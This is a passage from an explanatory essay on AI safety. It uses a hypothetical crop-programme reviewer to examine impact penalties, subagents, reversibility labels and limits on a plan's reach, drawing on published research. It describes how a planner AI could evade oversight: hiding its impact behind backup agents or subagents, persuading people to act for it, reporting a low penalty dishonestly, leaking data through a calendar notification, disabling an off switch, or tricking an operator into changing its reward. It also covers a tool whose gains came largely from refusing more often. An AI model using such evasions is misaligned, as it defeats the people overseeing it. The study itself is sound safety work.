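Another proposal is to list billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise any departure from the baseline. Whether this covers a subagent's actions depends on the baseline. Naiff and Goel say that subagents make no difference, because the measure counts changes regardless of who caused them. But some versions compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the subagent exists, the original agent can do nothing from then on, and Armstrong points out that its penalty will be zero whatever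 the subagent does. To avoid this, the baseline has to be a world in which the agent never acted.

Even that baseline fails if someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose two planners each treat twenty of the region's forty fields, and either would treat all forty if the other stopped. Each planner compares the actual world with one in which it did nothing, and finds forty treated fields in both. Each therefore counts its own impact as zero, although together they treated the whole region. Armstrong was the first to notice this backup-agent problem.

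A planner could deliberately hide its impact by building a backup agent. This looks harmless during the first task, because the two agents together do no more than the planner would have done alone. From the second task onwards, each agent can appear to have no impact because the other would act in its place. The agency could compare the pair with a world in which neither acts, but it would first need to know which agents to include.

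### What counts as an agent?

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have proposed two formal definitions of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is usually in the right-hand one. An experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left and lets the mouse find out. If the mouse then goes left, it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

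The other definition uses only a record of what the system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. One describes the system as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent that pursues a goal more or less efficiently. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

probability of being an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

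where *G* is the probability that the goal-based explanations gave to the observed behaviour and *D* is the probability that the rule-based ones gave to it. Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing coloured balloons. The formula compared the idea that it was heading for one of the balloons with the idea that it was merely reacting to whatever was in front of it.

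Both papers discuss thermostats. The other rows below extend the two tests to things that a crop programme might set up.

| System | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does a goal predict it better than a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, although its designers would have built it differently | About equally well |
| Script that orders seed every Monday | No, although its programmer might rewrite it | No, the rule is simpler |
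| Hired contractor | Yes, once somebody explains the change | Usually, but perhaps not if the contractor follows a fixed checklist |
| Newly founded company | Yes if it has staff, no if it exists only on paper | Unknown until it does something |

In the last case, there is no behaviour to explain, so *G* and *D* are equal and the formula returns its starting value of one half.

The definitions also seem to conflict on trained AI systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a network that has stopped learning as an agent, because it won't adapt, but they do count the network together with its training process. They also object that a method based only on actual behaviour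 can mistake the lucky rock for an agent. Their own method avoids this, but it requires someone to change the consequences and watch what happens. That may be easy for software in a simulation, but an agency reviewing a plan can't experiment on a company that doesn't exist yet.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices, such as where to draw its boundary and which goals count as meaningful. For example, a thermostat passes one of their tests for agency only if the boundary includes its designers. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

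The agency doesn't have to settle this, because it can choose a boundary and write it into the rule. The harder problem is that the planner can read the rule. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong warns that any imperfect definition may lead the planner to build a subagent just outside it. He had earlier considered detecting subagents by how they react to events. For instance, a subagent would deflect an approaching meteor, whereas lifeless matter would not. But the planner could program its subagent to ignore meteors.

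A formal definition may also cover things the agency never meant to forbid. If the organism in the crop programme is an insect that learns where to find food, it is as much an agent as the mouse, so releasing it breaks the rule.

### What a reviewer can check instead

The agency can avoid having to define "new agent" by forbidding things that new agents usually need and that leave a record. Each of these rules misses some new agents and blocks some harmless plans.

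| Forbidden item | What the ban catches | What it misses | Harmless plans it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New processes (running programs) | A copy of the planner on the agency's servers | Programs on other people's computers, and new instructions to a program that is already running | A script that reminds inspectors of their visits |
| New credentials (accounts, passwords and keys) | A subagent that needs its own access to the bank or laboratory | A subagent that borrows an existing login | A separate login for each inspector, which would make the records easier to audit |
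| Calls to AI models | A second model working under the planner's instructions | Ordinary software that pursues a goal, and people who consult a model on the planner's behalf | Asking a second model to check the planner's arithmetic |
| New contracts | A firm that agrees to carry out the planner's instructions | Informal favours, and new work under an old contract | Buying seed or renting a van |
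| New hires | Staff who report to the planner | Volunteers, and existing staff with new duties | Taking on seasonal workers to spray fields |

The first three bans are the easiest to enforce, because the agency can set its own computers to block a new process, refuse a password or cut off access to a model. But they can also disrupt routine work that AI systems now do with subagents. The programmer Simon Willison describes coding tools that use one subagent to review code, another to run tests and a third to find bugs. The test runner can report only the failures, which keeps pages of output away from the main agent. A ban on model calls would rule out all of these subagents, although none of them needs to outlive the task.

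The agency can't enforce all five bans and still run the programme, which depends on contractors. It could instead require the plan to list every process, credential, model, contract and hire, with an end date for each, and block anything not on the list. A clerk can compare the list with the records without deciding which entries are agents. End dates also help with the off-switch problem, because if a subagent is still running after the harvest, its passwords will have expired. But somebody has to approve the list, and a reviewer who can't follow the plan may not know why it needs a particular contractor.

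### Recruiting agents that already exist

All five bans apply only to the creation of something new, so a planner can avoid them by persuading someone who already has a job, a login and a laboratory. Naiff and Goel mention this as an alternative to building a subagent. Armstrong asks whether subagents include employees, people the AI has seduced, or even a whole population that has picked up an idea from it.

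Suppose the planner writes to a university researcher about an intriguing follow-up to the crop programme, and she spends the next five years on it with her own grant. Nobody has hired her or signed anything. To decide whether she is a subagent, the agency might ask whether she would have acted differently if the planner had a different goal. She probably would, because the planner would have sent her a different letter. But this test would also count a farmer who follows the planner's advice on when to sow, and the agency itself once it approved the plan.

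Armstrong tried grading subagents by how much information they process. He imagines a robot that has to fetch a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door seals the rest, and the location is announced only after the robot's maker has gone to sleep. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds, and the difference shows how much the robot decides for itself. Armstrong then adds a human guard, whom the robot could either kill with a bomb or talk into leaving. Talking takes far more information processing, so a limit on processing could forbid the conversation but allow the bomb. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

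Limiting whom the planner can contact would stop the letter to the researcher and could also help enforce a resource ceiling. But even if the planner could communicate only with its reviewers, it could still persuade them, and it needs their approval.

It may be more practical to limit the resources agents need, so that the limits apply to every agent, including new ones. If the agency controls the stock of the organism, for example, the same limits apply whether the person collecting it is a contractor, a volunteer or someone the planner has persuaded to help. However, this protects only what the agency controls, which doesn't include the researcher's laboratory or grant.

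## Can reversibility be verified without predicting consequences?

Controlling the stock of the organism limits how much harm anyone can do with it. The agency's second constraint, that it can reverse the programme, deals with harm that happens anyway. But "reversible" can mean three things, and a plan may be reversible in one sense but not the others.

### Restoring, compensating and stopping

In the strictest sense, reversing an action means restoring the earlier state. Databases do this with *transactions*. A bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another, and if the second step fails, the database restores the old balance, which is called a *rollback*. This works because the database has kept the old balance and hasn't let anyone act on the new one.

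A system can't keep a job's unfinished changes hidden if the job lasts for months. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed running such a job as a *saga*, a series of short transactions that each have a *compensating* action. If the last booking for a trip fails, for example, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller again has no trip, but has lost the cancellation fees. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an email, which the sender can correct but can't unsend.

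The third sense is being able to stop partway. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to paint a car pink and builds tiny self-copying machines to do it. Switching the AI off might not affect the machines it has already made. In an "abortable" plan, the AI builds them so that an abort instruction makes every machine, including the copies, quietly destroy itself. The half-finished plan and the abort together have very little effect on the world, though the car might stay half pink.

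The crop programme shows the same difference between stopping and aborting. Contractors can stop releasing the organism on any day, but the organisms already in the fields would keep breeding. The plan would be abortable if the organism could survive only where contractors sprayed a nutrient every week. The agency could then end the programme by cancelling the spraying, without help from the planner, which might have a hidden goal that favours continuing. Cancelling would not undo damage to crops, so the agency might still have to compensate farmers.

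### A way back from every state

Lamport's "always possibly" condition can express both restoration and compensation. In branching-time logic, which describes the different futures that could follow each state, it becomes:

AG EF *acceptable*

A means "along every path", G "at every point", E "along at least one path" and F "eventually". Together they require that, wherever the programme gets to, at least one path from there leads to an acceptable state. The condition requires restoration if only the original state counts as acceptable, but allows compensation if "old crop replanted and farmers paid" also counts. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) uses "resettability" for the version in which a system can always get back to its reset state.

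Suppose the crop programme has only five states, of which the first and fourth are acceptable.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old crop, no organism | 2 |
| 2 | Organism in one test field | 1, 3 |
| 3 | Organism in every field | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Organism cleared, old crop replanted | None |
| 5 | Organism living in wild plants | None |

A checker marks states 1 and 4. It then marks any state that can lead directly to a marked one, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. It marks state 2 because it can lead to 1, and state 3 because it can lead to 4. It never marks state 5, which the programme can reach through 2 and 3, so the condition fails.

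If the organism can't live in wild plants, the step from 3 to 5 disappears and the condition holds. It also holds if the organism can live there but somebody knows how to clear it, which adds a step from 5 to 4. The contractors' instructions for releasing the organism are the same in all three versions. Only the biology differs, and the written plan doesn't settle that. A checker can therefore verify the return path only in a model of the *transitions*, meaning which states can follow which.

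The agency could use a deliberately cautious model. When checking a budget, a model that allows too many steps is always safe, but when checking for a return path, an extra step might supply a way back that doesn't exist. A cautious model must therefore include every harmful step that nobody has ruled out and leave out every recovery step that nobody has demonstrated. This model gives the table above, and the agency would reject the plan until somebody produced evidence about the wild plants.

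The condition also requires only that a path exists. A path would satisfy it even if it depended on an unusually cold winter, took a century, or required knowledge that only the planner had. The agency needs a path that it can follow itself in a reasonable time, regardless of the weather or what the planner does.

The model's size is less of a problem than its accuracy, at least for software. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (2015) proves that, for one version of the condition, a checker can get the right answer by examining only some of the states. This doesn't help if the model leaves out the wild plants.

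### Measuring lost options

The return-path condition is pass or fail, so a plan that permanently ruins one meadow gets the same result as a plan that ruins a hundred. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed a graded alternative for agents that learn from rewards. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action makes other states harder to reach.

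Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 0 if the agent can't get there at all and 1 if it is already there, and in some versions it falls with each step the journey takes. The penalty is

(1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

where the sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The "max" stops gains in one place from cancelling losses in another.

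In their main example, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Suppose only two things can vary, where the agent is (A or B) and whether the vase is whole. That makes four states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vase is whole. If we ignore travel time, breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Walking round the vase incurs no penalty.

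With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach (0.5), and breaking both puts six out of reach (0.75). An agent penalised only for being unable to return to the start would get the maximum penalty after breaking the first vase, so it would have no reason to spare the second.

Some tasks require irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid it. Krakovna and colleagues instead multiply the penalty for such actions by a chosen weight. With a suitable weight, the reward for making an omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few seconds is smaller than the penalty for breaking the vase.

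The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it off the belt so that the customer can't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, that incentive disappears, but the agent may undo its own useful work to get closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing for one step, and to project both cases forward to catch delayed effects. They point out that this baseline also has a flaw. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment, so it would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

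These early results come from very small simulated worlds. With the one-step baseline, agents using relative reachability left the sushi alone, kept a vase intact and avoided pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Agents using the return-to-start penalty failed the box test with every baseline. But Krakovna and colleagues picked the best weight for each world separately, using a score of what the designers really wanted, and designers would not normally have such a score. The agents also had a perfect simulator for working out what would have happened if they had done nothing. In another test, with an off switch, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was a world without their actions.

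For the crop agency, this measure takes more prediction than the return-path condition, because someone has to estimate how easy it is to reach each state, including those nobody cares about. It also counts all states equally. Calculated as in the vase example, the penalty would be about 0.999 for shredding ten worthless notes but only 0.5 for destroying the last store of the old seed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, possibly learned from human feedback, but the agency would then need to know which states matter.

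### Labels instead of predictions

A developer can avoid these calculations by classifying each action in advance. A program then uses the action's class to determine whether the agent may go ahead, without predicting anything about the particular plan. Zhai and colleagues sort AI agents' actions into four classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five and suggests a rule for each.

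| Waghmare and Sufi's class | Closest class in Zhai and colleagues | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Idempotent | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | Reversible | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Compensable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | None | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
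| Irreversible | Irreversible | Sending private data to outsiders | Never act alone |

Zhai and colleagues tested their labels on agents whose users changed their minds halfway through a task, such as planning an event. Their program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for it if possible, and continues from there. Its results scored 3.07 on a five-point scale, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, which was not a meaningful difference. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per task, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Correct labels can therefore save a lot of work, but the experiment couldn't test whether the labels were correct, because the tools were simulations that came already labelled.

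*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and, before an agent acts, looks for a way to undo the action. People first write down which tool undoes which, what each compensating action fails to restore, and which actions cannot be undone. The program searches these notes for a sequence of undo steps and scores each step between 0 and 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

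Kang and colleagues tried this with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved at the airline, but five did worse at the shop, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program often refused returns and exchanges there, which customers can have good reasons to want.

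Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version that kept only the notes about exact inverses. The airline had no such notes, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The researchers accept that they haven't shown any benefit beyond refusing more often. They also never ran the undo sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

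Waghmare and Sufi offer the widest set of labels and some real recovery tests in a preprint dated November 2026 from Two Much Labs, a small group in Singapore. They labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that AI agents can connect to. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi wrote these labels with AI assistance, and the second review was not independent either. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels and 67 were stricter, though Waghmare and Sufi don't present this as a measure of accuracy. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. A label therefore still contains a prediction that somebody made when writing it, and the program can't re-examine that prediction.

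One of their tests shows that such a prediction can depend on the browser and the kind of text field. They typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. A plain text box came back with the draft in Chromium and Firefox, but empty in Safari. A more elaborate text editor came back empty in all three, so no single label for "close tab" would be right.

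### Where labels fail

Steps that are each reversible can add up to something irreversible. Suppose farmers can replant a treated field with seed from a neighbour who still grows the old crop. Treating any one of the region's forty fields is reversible, but after contractors treat the fortieth, nobody has any old seed left. A checker that scores a plan by its weakest step would find nothing wrong, because every step looks the same as the first. The return-path condition would catch the problem, since it applies to the state after all forty treatments, but only if the model tracks the seed.

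Information leaks work the same way. An agent that reads a private file and then fetches a web page can put the file's contents into the address it requests, even though reading the file changes nothing and fetching a page looks harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's program therefore treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks on an agent, 29 of which had an identifiable harmful action. The program would have asked for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asked before every change. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks.

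Other people's later work can also block recovery. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a document and then somebody else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A program that merged the versions could keep the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, it had to leave the decision to a person.

The result was worse in Git, a system for tracking versions of software, because the undo command removes the most recent change. When a colleague had added a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the original would have reported a perfect recovery.

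The crop programme would have this problem on a larger scale. A year after the first release, farmers may have sold their spraying equipment and signed contracts for the new harvest. Putting the old crop back would then harm people who had relied on the change.

Some effects can't be undone. If the programme publishes its disease maps, deleting them doesn't make buyers forget which farms had the disease. If a contractor dies in a spraying accident, money can help the family but doesn't reverse the death. If farmers hear that the old crop is unsafe and believe it, a correction may not persuade all of them.

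A planner could also exploit how a label treats side effects. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. But if a change merely triggers a notification, they label it by whether the agent can undo the change itself. A planner could therefore pass information to somebody by editing a shared calendar entry, letting the notification go out, and then restoring the entry.

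### What a reviewer can demand

For Waghmare and Sufi, the existence of an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The agency can turn these into demands that it can check without following the planner's reasoning:

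- The plan must say what the agency needs to save before each stage, and the agency must save it somewhere the planner can't reach. For the crop, that means enough seed for all forty fields.
- Somebody other than the planner must have carried out the recovery successfully, and must have checked that it leaves other people's later work alone.
- The plan must say how long recovery remains possible. If the organism breeds in June, the window may close at the end of May.
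- The plan must state what recovery would cost and what it would not bring back, and the agency must reserve the money before the stage begins.

A monitor can enforce part of this by blocking a stage until it has confirmation that the saved copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi's program has such a rule, and if the confirmation doesn't arrive, it treats the action as if there were no copy. An action that can't meet the demands may still be worth approving, but the agency should approve it as an irreversible action.

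Organisations may have to build much of this themselves. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to AI agents that keep information between tasks. They found much more about storing and retrieving that information than about recovering from mistakes, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't undo its effects on the world, and an agent that has forgotten making a payment may make it again.

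For files and databases, a recovery test can come close to replacing prediction, because people can copy the whole system and try the recovery on the copy. Nobody can copy a region, and clearing the organism from one test field wouldn't prove that the agency could clear it from forty. The agency could limit the number of fields under treatment at any time to twice the number it has already cleared in a single test. A clerk can check that rule with a list of fields and dates. If clearing fails at eight fields, the agency still has the other thirty-two, provided the organism hasn't already reached the wild plants.

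## Can a plan's reach in space, time and causation be bounded?

The agency's fourth constraint required the programme's effects to stay inside the region. A plan's *reach* is how far its effects extend in space, time and along chains of cause and effect. Engineers have limited the reach of rockets for decades, and their methods show what a reliable limit needs.

### Stopping a rocket before it crosses a line

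During a rocket launch, a safety officer or onboard computer keeps calculating where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this the instantaneous impact point. Engineers draw lines on a map beforehand to protect populated areas. If the impact point gets too close to a line, the officer or computer ends the flight by destroying the rocket or cutting its engines. Neither needs to know why the rocket is off course or how its guidance software works.

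A rocket on its way to orbit may have to pass over land, so the lines have gaps, called gates. A rocket that misses its gate is not allowed to continue. According to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), the 4,600 launches from Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg over fifty years had not killed or seriously injured any worker or member of the public. Geography also helped, since rockets from Vandenberg flew on headings that avoided populated areas.

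The lines have to keep the risk to the public within fixed limits. *Safety criteria*, in the eCFR (the online text of US federal regulations), limits the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch and the risk to any one person to 1 in a million.

The method depends on known physics, continuous tracking and a trusted way to stop the rocket. The physics is fairly simple, because a rocket without thrust mostly falls. The National Research Council notes that the impact-point calculation leaves out wind and air resistance, although the safety display uses measured winds to show where debris would probably land.

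If tracking fails, the officer can still calculate how soon the rocket might become dangerous. Suppose the impact point is 60 kilometres from the nearest line and moves at most 4 kilometres per second. It needs at least 15 seconds to reach the line. If the destruct system takes 2 seconds to work, the officer can wait at most 13 seconds for the data to return. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes flight-safety software with a rule like this.

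Engineers must also allow for failure of the destruct system. They must set the limits so that ending a flight doesn't put the public at more risk than letting it continue, as it might if the wreckage fell on a city.

The crop agency has none of these advantages. It doesn't know how the organism spreads, its inspectors can't follow every individual organism, and it can't send a signal that kills all of the organisms. But the launch rules also allow a simpler method, physical containment, in which the operator shows that the rocket has too little energy for its hazards to reach beyond an area cleared of people.

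A sterile organism would be the agency's closest equivalent. If each one lived for at most ten days and travelled at most 500 metres a day, none could get more than five kilometres from its release point. That would justify the five-kilometre strip along the region's border, if the agency had good evidence of the organism's sterility, lifespan and speed.

A limit in space covers only the effects someone has chosen to track. The public-risk limit counts casualties from debris, toxic releases and blast. It would not cover a satellite that reached orbit without endangering anyone below and then jammed radio signals on another continent for ten years.

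### When the actions stop and when the effects stop

A time limit can apply to a plan's actions or to its effects. A clerk with a calendar can check that contractors release nothing after 31 August, but whether the programme's effects end by then depends on biology and on what farmers do with the disease maps.

A deadline for action is still useful, because after it passes the planner can't respond to events or defend what it has built. But like an off switch, it doesn't affect anything the planner has already started.

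A designer could try to build an AI whose goal doesn't depend on anything that happens after the deadline, instead of limiting the AI's effects. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It learns by reinforcement, meaning it looks for actions that earn a numerical reward. A powerful reinforcement learner would normally have a reason to take control of whatever provides its reward, and of anyone who might interfere.

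BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's reward is fixed, so power outside the room can't increase it.

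Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and someone could change them later. The agent might come to believe that its real reward is whatever number is in memory, and trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent can't learn from experience that this belief is wrong.

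Their remedy is to give the agent an initial preference for models of the world that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units make a model about a thousand times less likely at the start. Simulating the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so the agent will tend to prefer models in which that world stands still until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof rests on three assumptions:

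- The agent's set of possible models includes the true one. To ensure this, the agent would have to consider so many models that no real computer could run it.
- Any accurate model that is not harmless takes more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated tasks and found that agents for larger environments tended to use larger networks. They don't claim that this settles the matter.
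- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Like the promise that the disease will eventually disappear, the guarantee has no deadline, so no finite record could show it to be false. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

Even if this works, it limits the agent's motives, not its effects. The operator leaves the room remembering what was on the screen and may act on it for years. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could find such mistakes and adjust, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. That seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but a single convincing mistake about an organism that reproduces could be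 impossible to correct.

The argument also applies only to an agent that cares about nothing beyond the current episode. If the planner has a hidden goal that extends further, putting it in the same room wouldn't remove that goal.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to limit effects of every kind at once. Their AI maximises

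*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at its task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and *μ* sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

The proposal mentioned earlier that lists billions of facts about the world takes as its baseline a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. To make that world a real possibility, the switch-on signal passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI estimates how likely each combination of facts is if the signal got through and if it didn't. In one version, *R* is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any combination.

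The idea is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing many of these facts. The AI only needs to estimate how they would turn out, so nobody has to measure them.

The formula for *R* can give a tiny penalty to a large change, however. Suppose the list has ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, so that each of the 1,024 combinations has a probability of about 0.001. If the AI makes one fact certain, half the combinations become impossible and the other half become twice as likely. No probability changes by more than about 0.001, so the penalty is tiny. Adding up the sizes of all the changes and halving the total gives 0.5, which reflects the AI's effect much better. Armstrong and Levinstein leave room for other formulas, so this flaw looks repairable.

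Setting *μ* is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the next step down might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, and that there may be no safe setting in between.

For the crop agency, the main obstacle is that the AI calculates its own penalty from its own predictions. A reviewer who doesn't understand the plan's mechanism can't check that penalty, and a dishonest planner could report a low one.

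### Why small impact is hard to define

Every action affects everything at least slightly. Lifting a hand, for example, changes its gravitational pull on every other object. If *R* counted how many things an action affects, every action would get the same maximum score, and *u* − *μR* would rank actions exactly as *u* alone does. A weak AI with a crude picture of the world might miss most of these effects, so the penalty could appear to work in testing and then fail once the AI became more capable.

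Measuring the size of physical changes doesn't solve this. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, which noticeably shifts the orbits of the planets after a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The list of facts therefore has to reflect what people care about.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, turn tiny differences into large ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that an agent heavily penalized for its impact would do nothing, because almost any movement eventually changes the weather. If the penalty is light enough for the agent to act, the agent may fail to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent can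 foresee more consequences of moving.

An agent may also undo its effects to return to the baseline, which is known as *offsetting*. This is sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it behind itself so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. The one-step baseline described earlier stops an agent from undoing its useful work, but it also removes the reason to close the door, because the agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door and closing it doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a new baseline is needed.

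The agent could also try to keep the rest of the world on the course it would otherwise have taken. It might manipulate its programmers into behaving as though it had never been switched on, or build a system to control the weather so that its later actions would no longer affect the weather. Both would keep many of the listed facts close to the baseline, but would require enormous interference.

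### Which consequences of a cure are allowed?

Suppose people ask an AI to cure cancer and otherwise change as little as possible. A cure has many consequences that people would expect and mostly welcome. Patients notice that they are well, hospitals lose income from cancer treatment, and the population grows. If the AI is penalized for these effects, it has a reason to hide the cure from the patients, or to kill enough other people to keep the death rate where it was.

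The designers could exempt all of the cure's consequences. But if the cure is an organism that copies itself and goes on to destroy wildlife, that destruction would be exempt too. People can easily say which consequences they would accept, but only by judging which are good, and measuring impact was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

Perhaps the penalty could exempt only the consequences that most possible cures share. Patients would notice almost any cure, for example, but few cures would destroy wildlife. However, if an AI had to shut down a damaged nuclear plant and most ways of doing so released some radioactivity, this rule would exempt a typical release, even though people would want as little as possible.

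Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the AI's success with the same success achieved by luck. In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and if that share has done better than all the others a year later, the AI's owners announce it. If the AI had been off, a random choice would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the same announcement. The penalty compares the two worlds in which the announcement happens, so it ignores the profit and counts only the AI's other effects. This works if luck could plausibly have produced the result. A random message has almost no chance of containing a cure for cancer, so a world in which one did would be a very strange baseline.

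The crop agency's fourth constraint, "its effects stay inside the region", has the same problem. If the programme works, the region will grow more food, which may lower prices and farmers' incomes elsewhere. Taken literally, the constraint would rule out almost any successful programme, so the agency has to say which effects it means, such as the spread of the living organism.

### Three ways to make the problem easier

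One reply to the problem of chaos is to count only the effects the AI can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because it serves apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. If each candidate's chance of winning looks the same in advance with and without the AI, the breakfast adds nothing to the penalty, which seems right.

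But this makes the penalty depend on who makes the forecast. A planner could reduce its foreseeable impact by not investigating a risk. If the agency relies on its own foresight instead, it will miss most effects of a plan it doesn't understand. The penalty also depends on which facts are listed. An AI that releases a poison may be able to predict that many people will die but not who they will be, so the list would have to include the number of deaths as well as each person's fate.

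Operators could also use the measure to choose which effects to review. The AI lists a plan's predicted effects from largest to smallest, and the operators decide which ones to allow. For the cancer cure, they could accept the lower hospital income and reject the self-copying organism. The measure then doesn't have to separate good effects from bad ones, but it must not leave out any large effect, and the list must be short enough for people to read carefully. Such a list could be very useful to the crop agency if the planner is honest, but if the planner has a hidden goal, it would be no more useful than the planner's list of expected outside contributions.

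The agency could instead restrict the physical and information channels through which a plan can have effects, without measuring the effects themselves. Physical containment restricts a rocket's effects by limiting its energy. BoMAI's room restricts information, with walls that Cohen and colleagues designed to block every known way for it to leave. An inspector can examine a wall, a cable or an air filter without predicting what the planner would do if it weren't there. This approach therefore suits a reviewer who can't follow the plan's mechanism better than the other two replies.

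However, a useful plan needs at least one open channel, and whatever passes through it can still do harm. One version of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal exempts the AI's message from the penalty, and they acknowledge that this confines the risk to the message but doesn't make the message safe. The crop agency could keep the organism in a sealed greenhouse while inspectors test its lifespan and confirm that it is sterile. But to treat the region's forty fields, the agency has to release the organism and then rely on those test results and the five-kilometre strip.

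## Do checks on power-seeking work whatever the planner wants?

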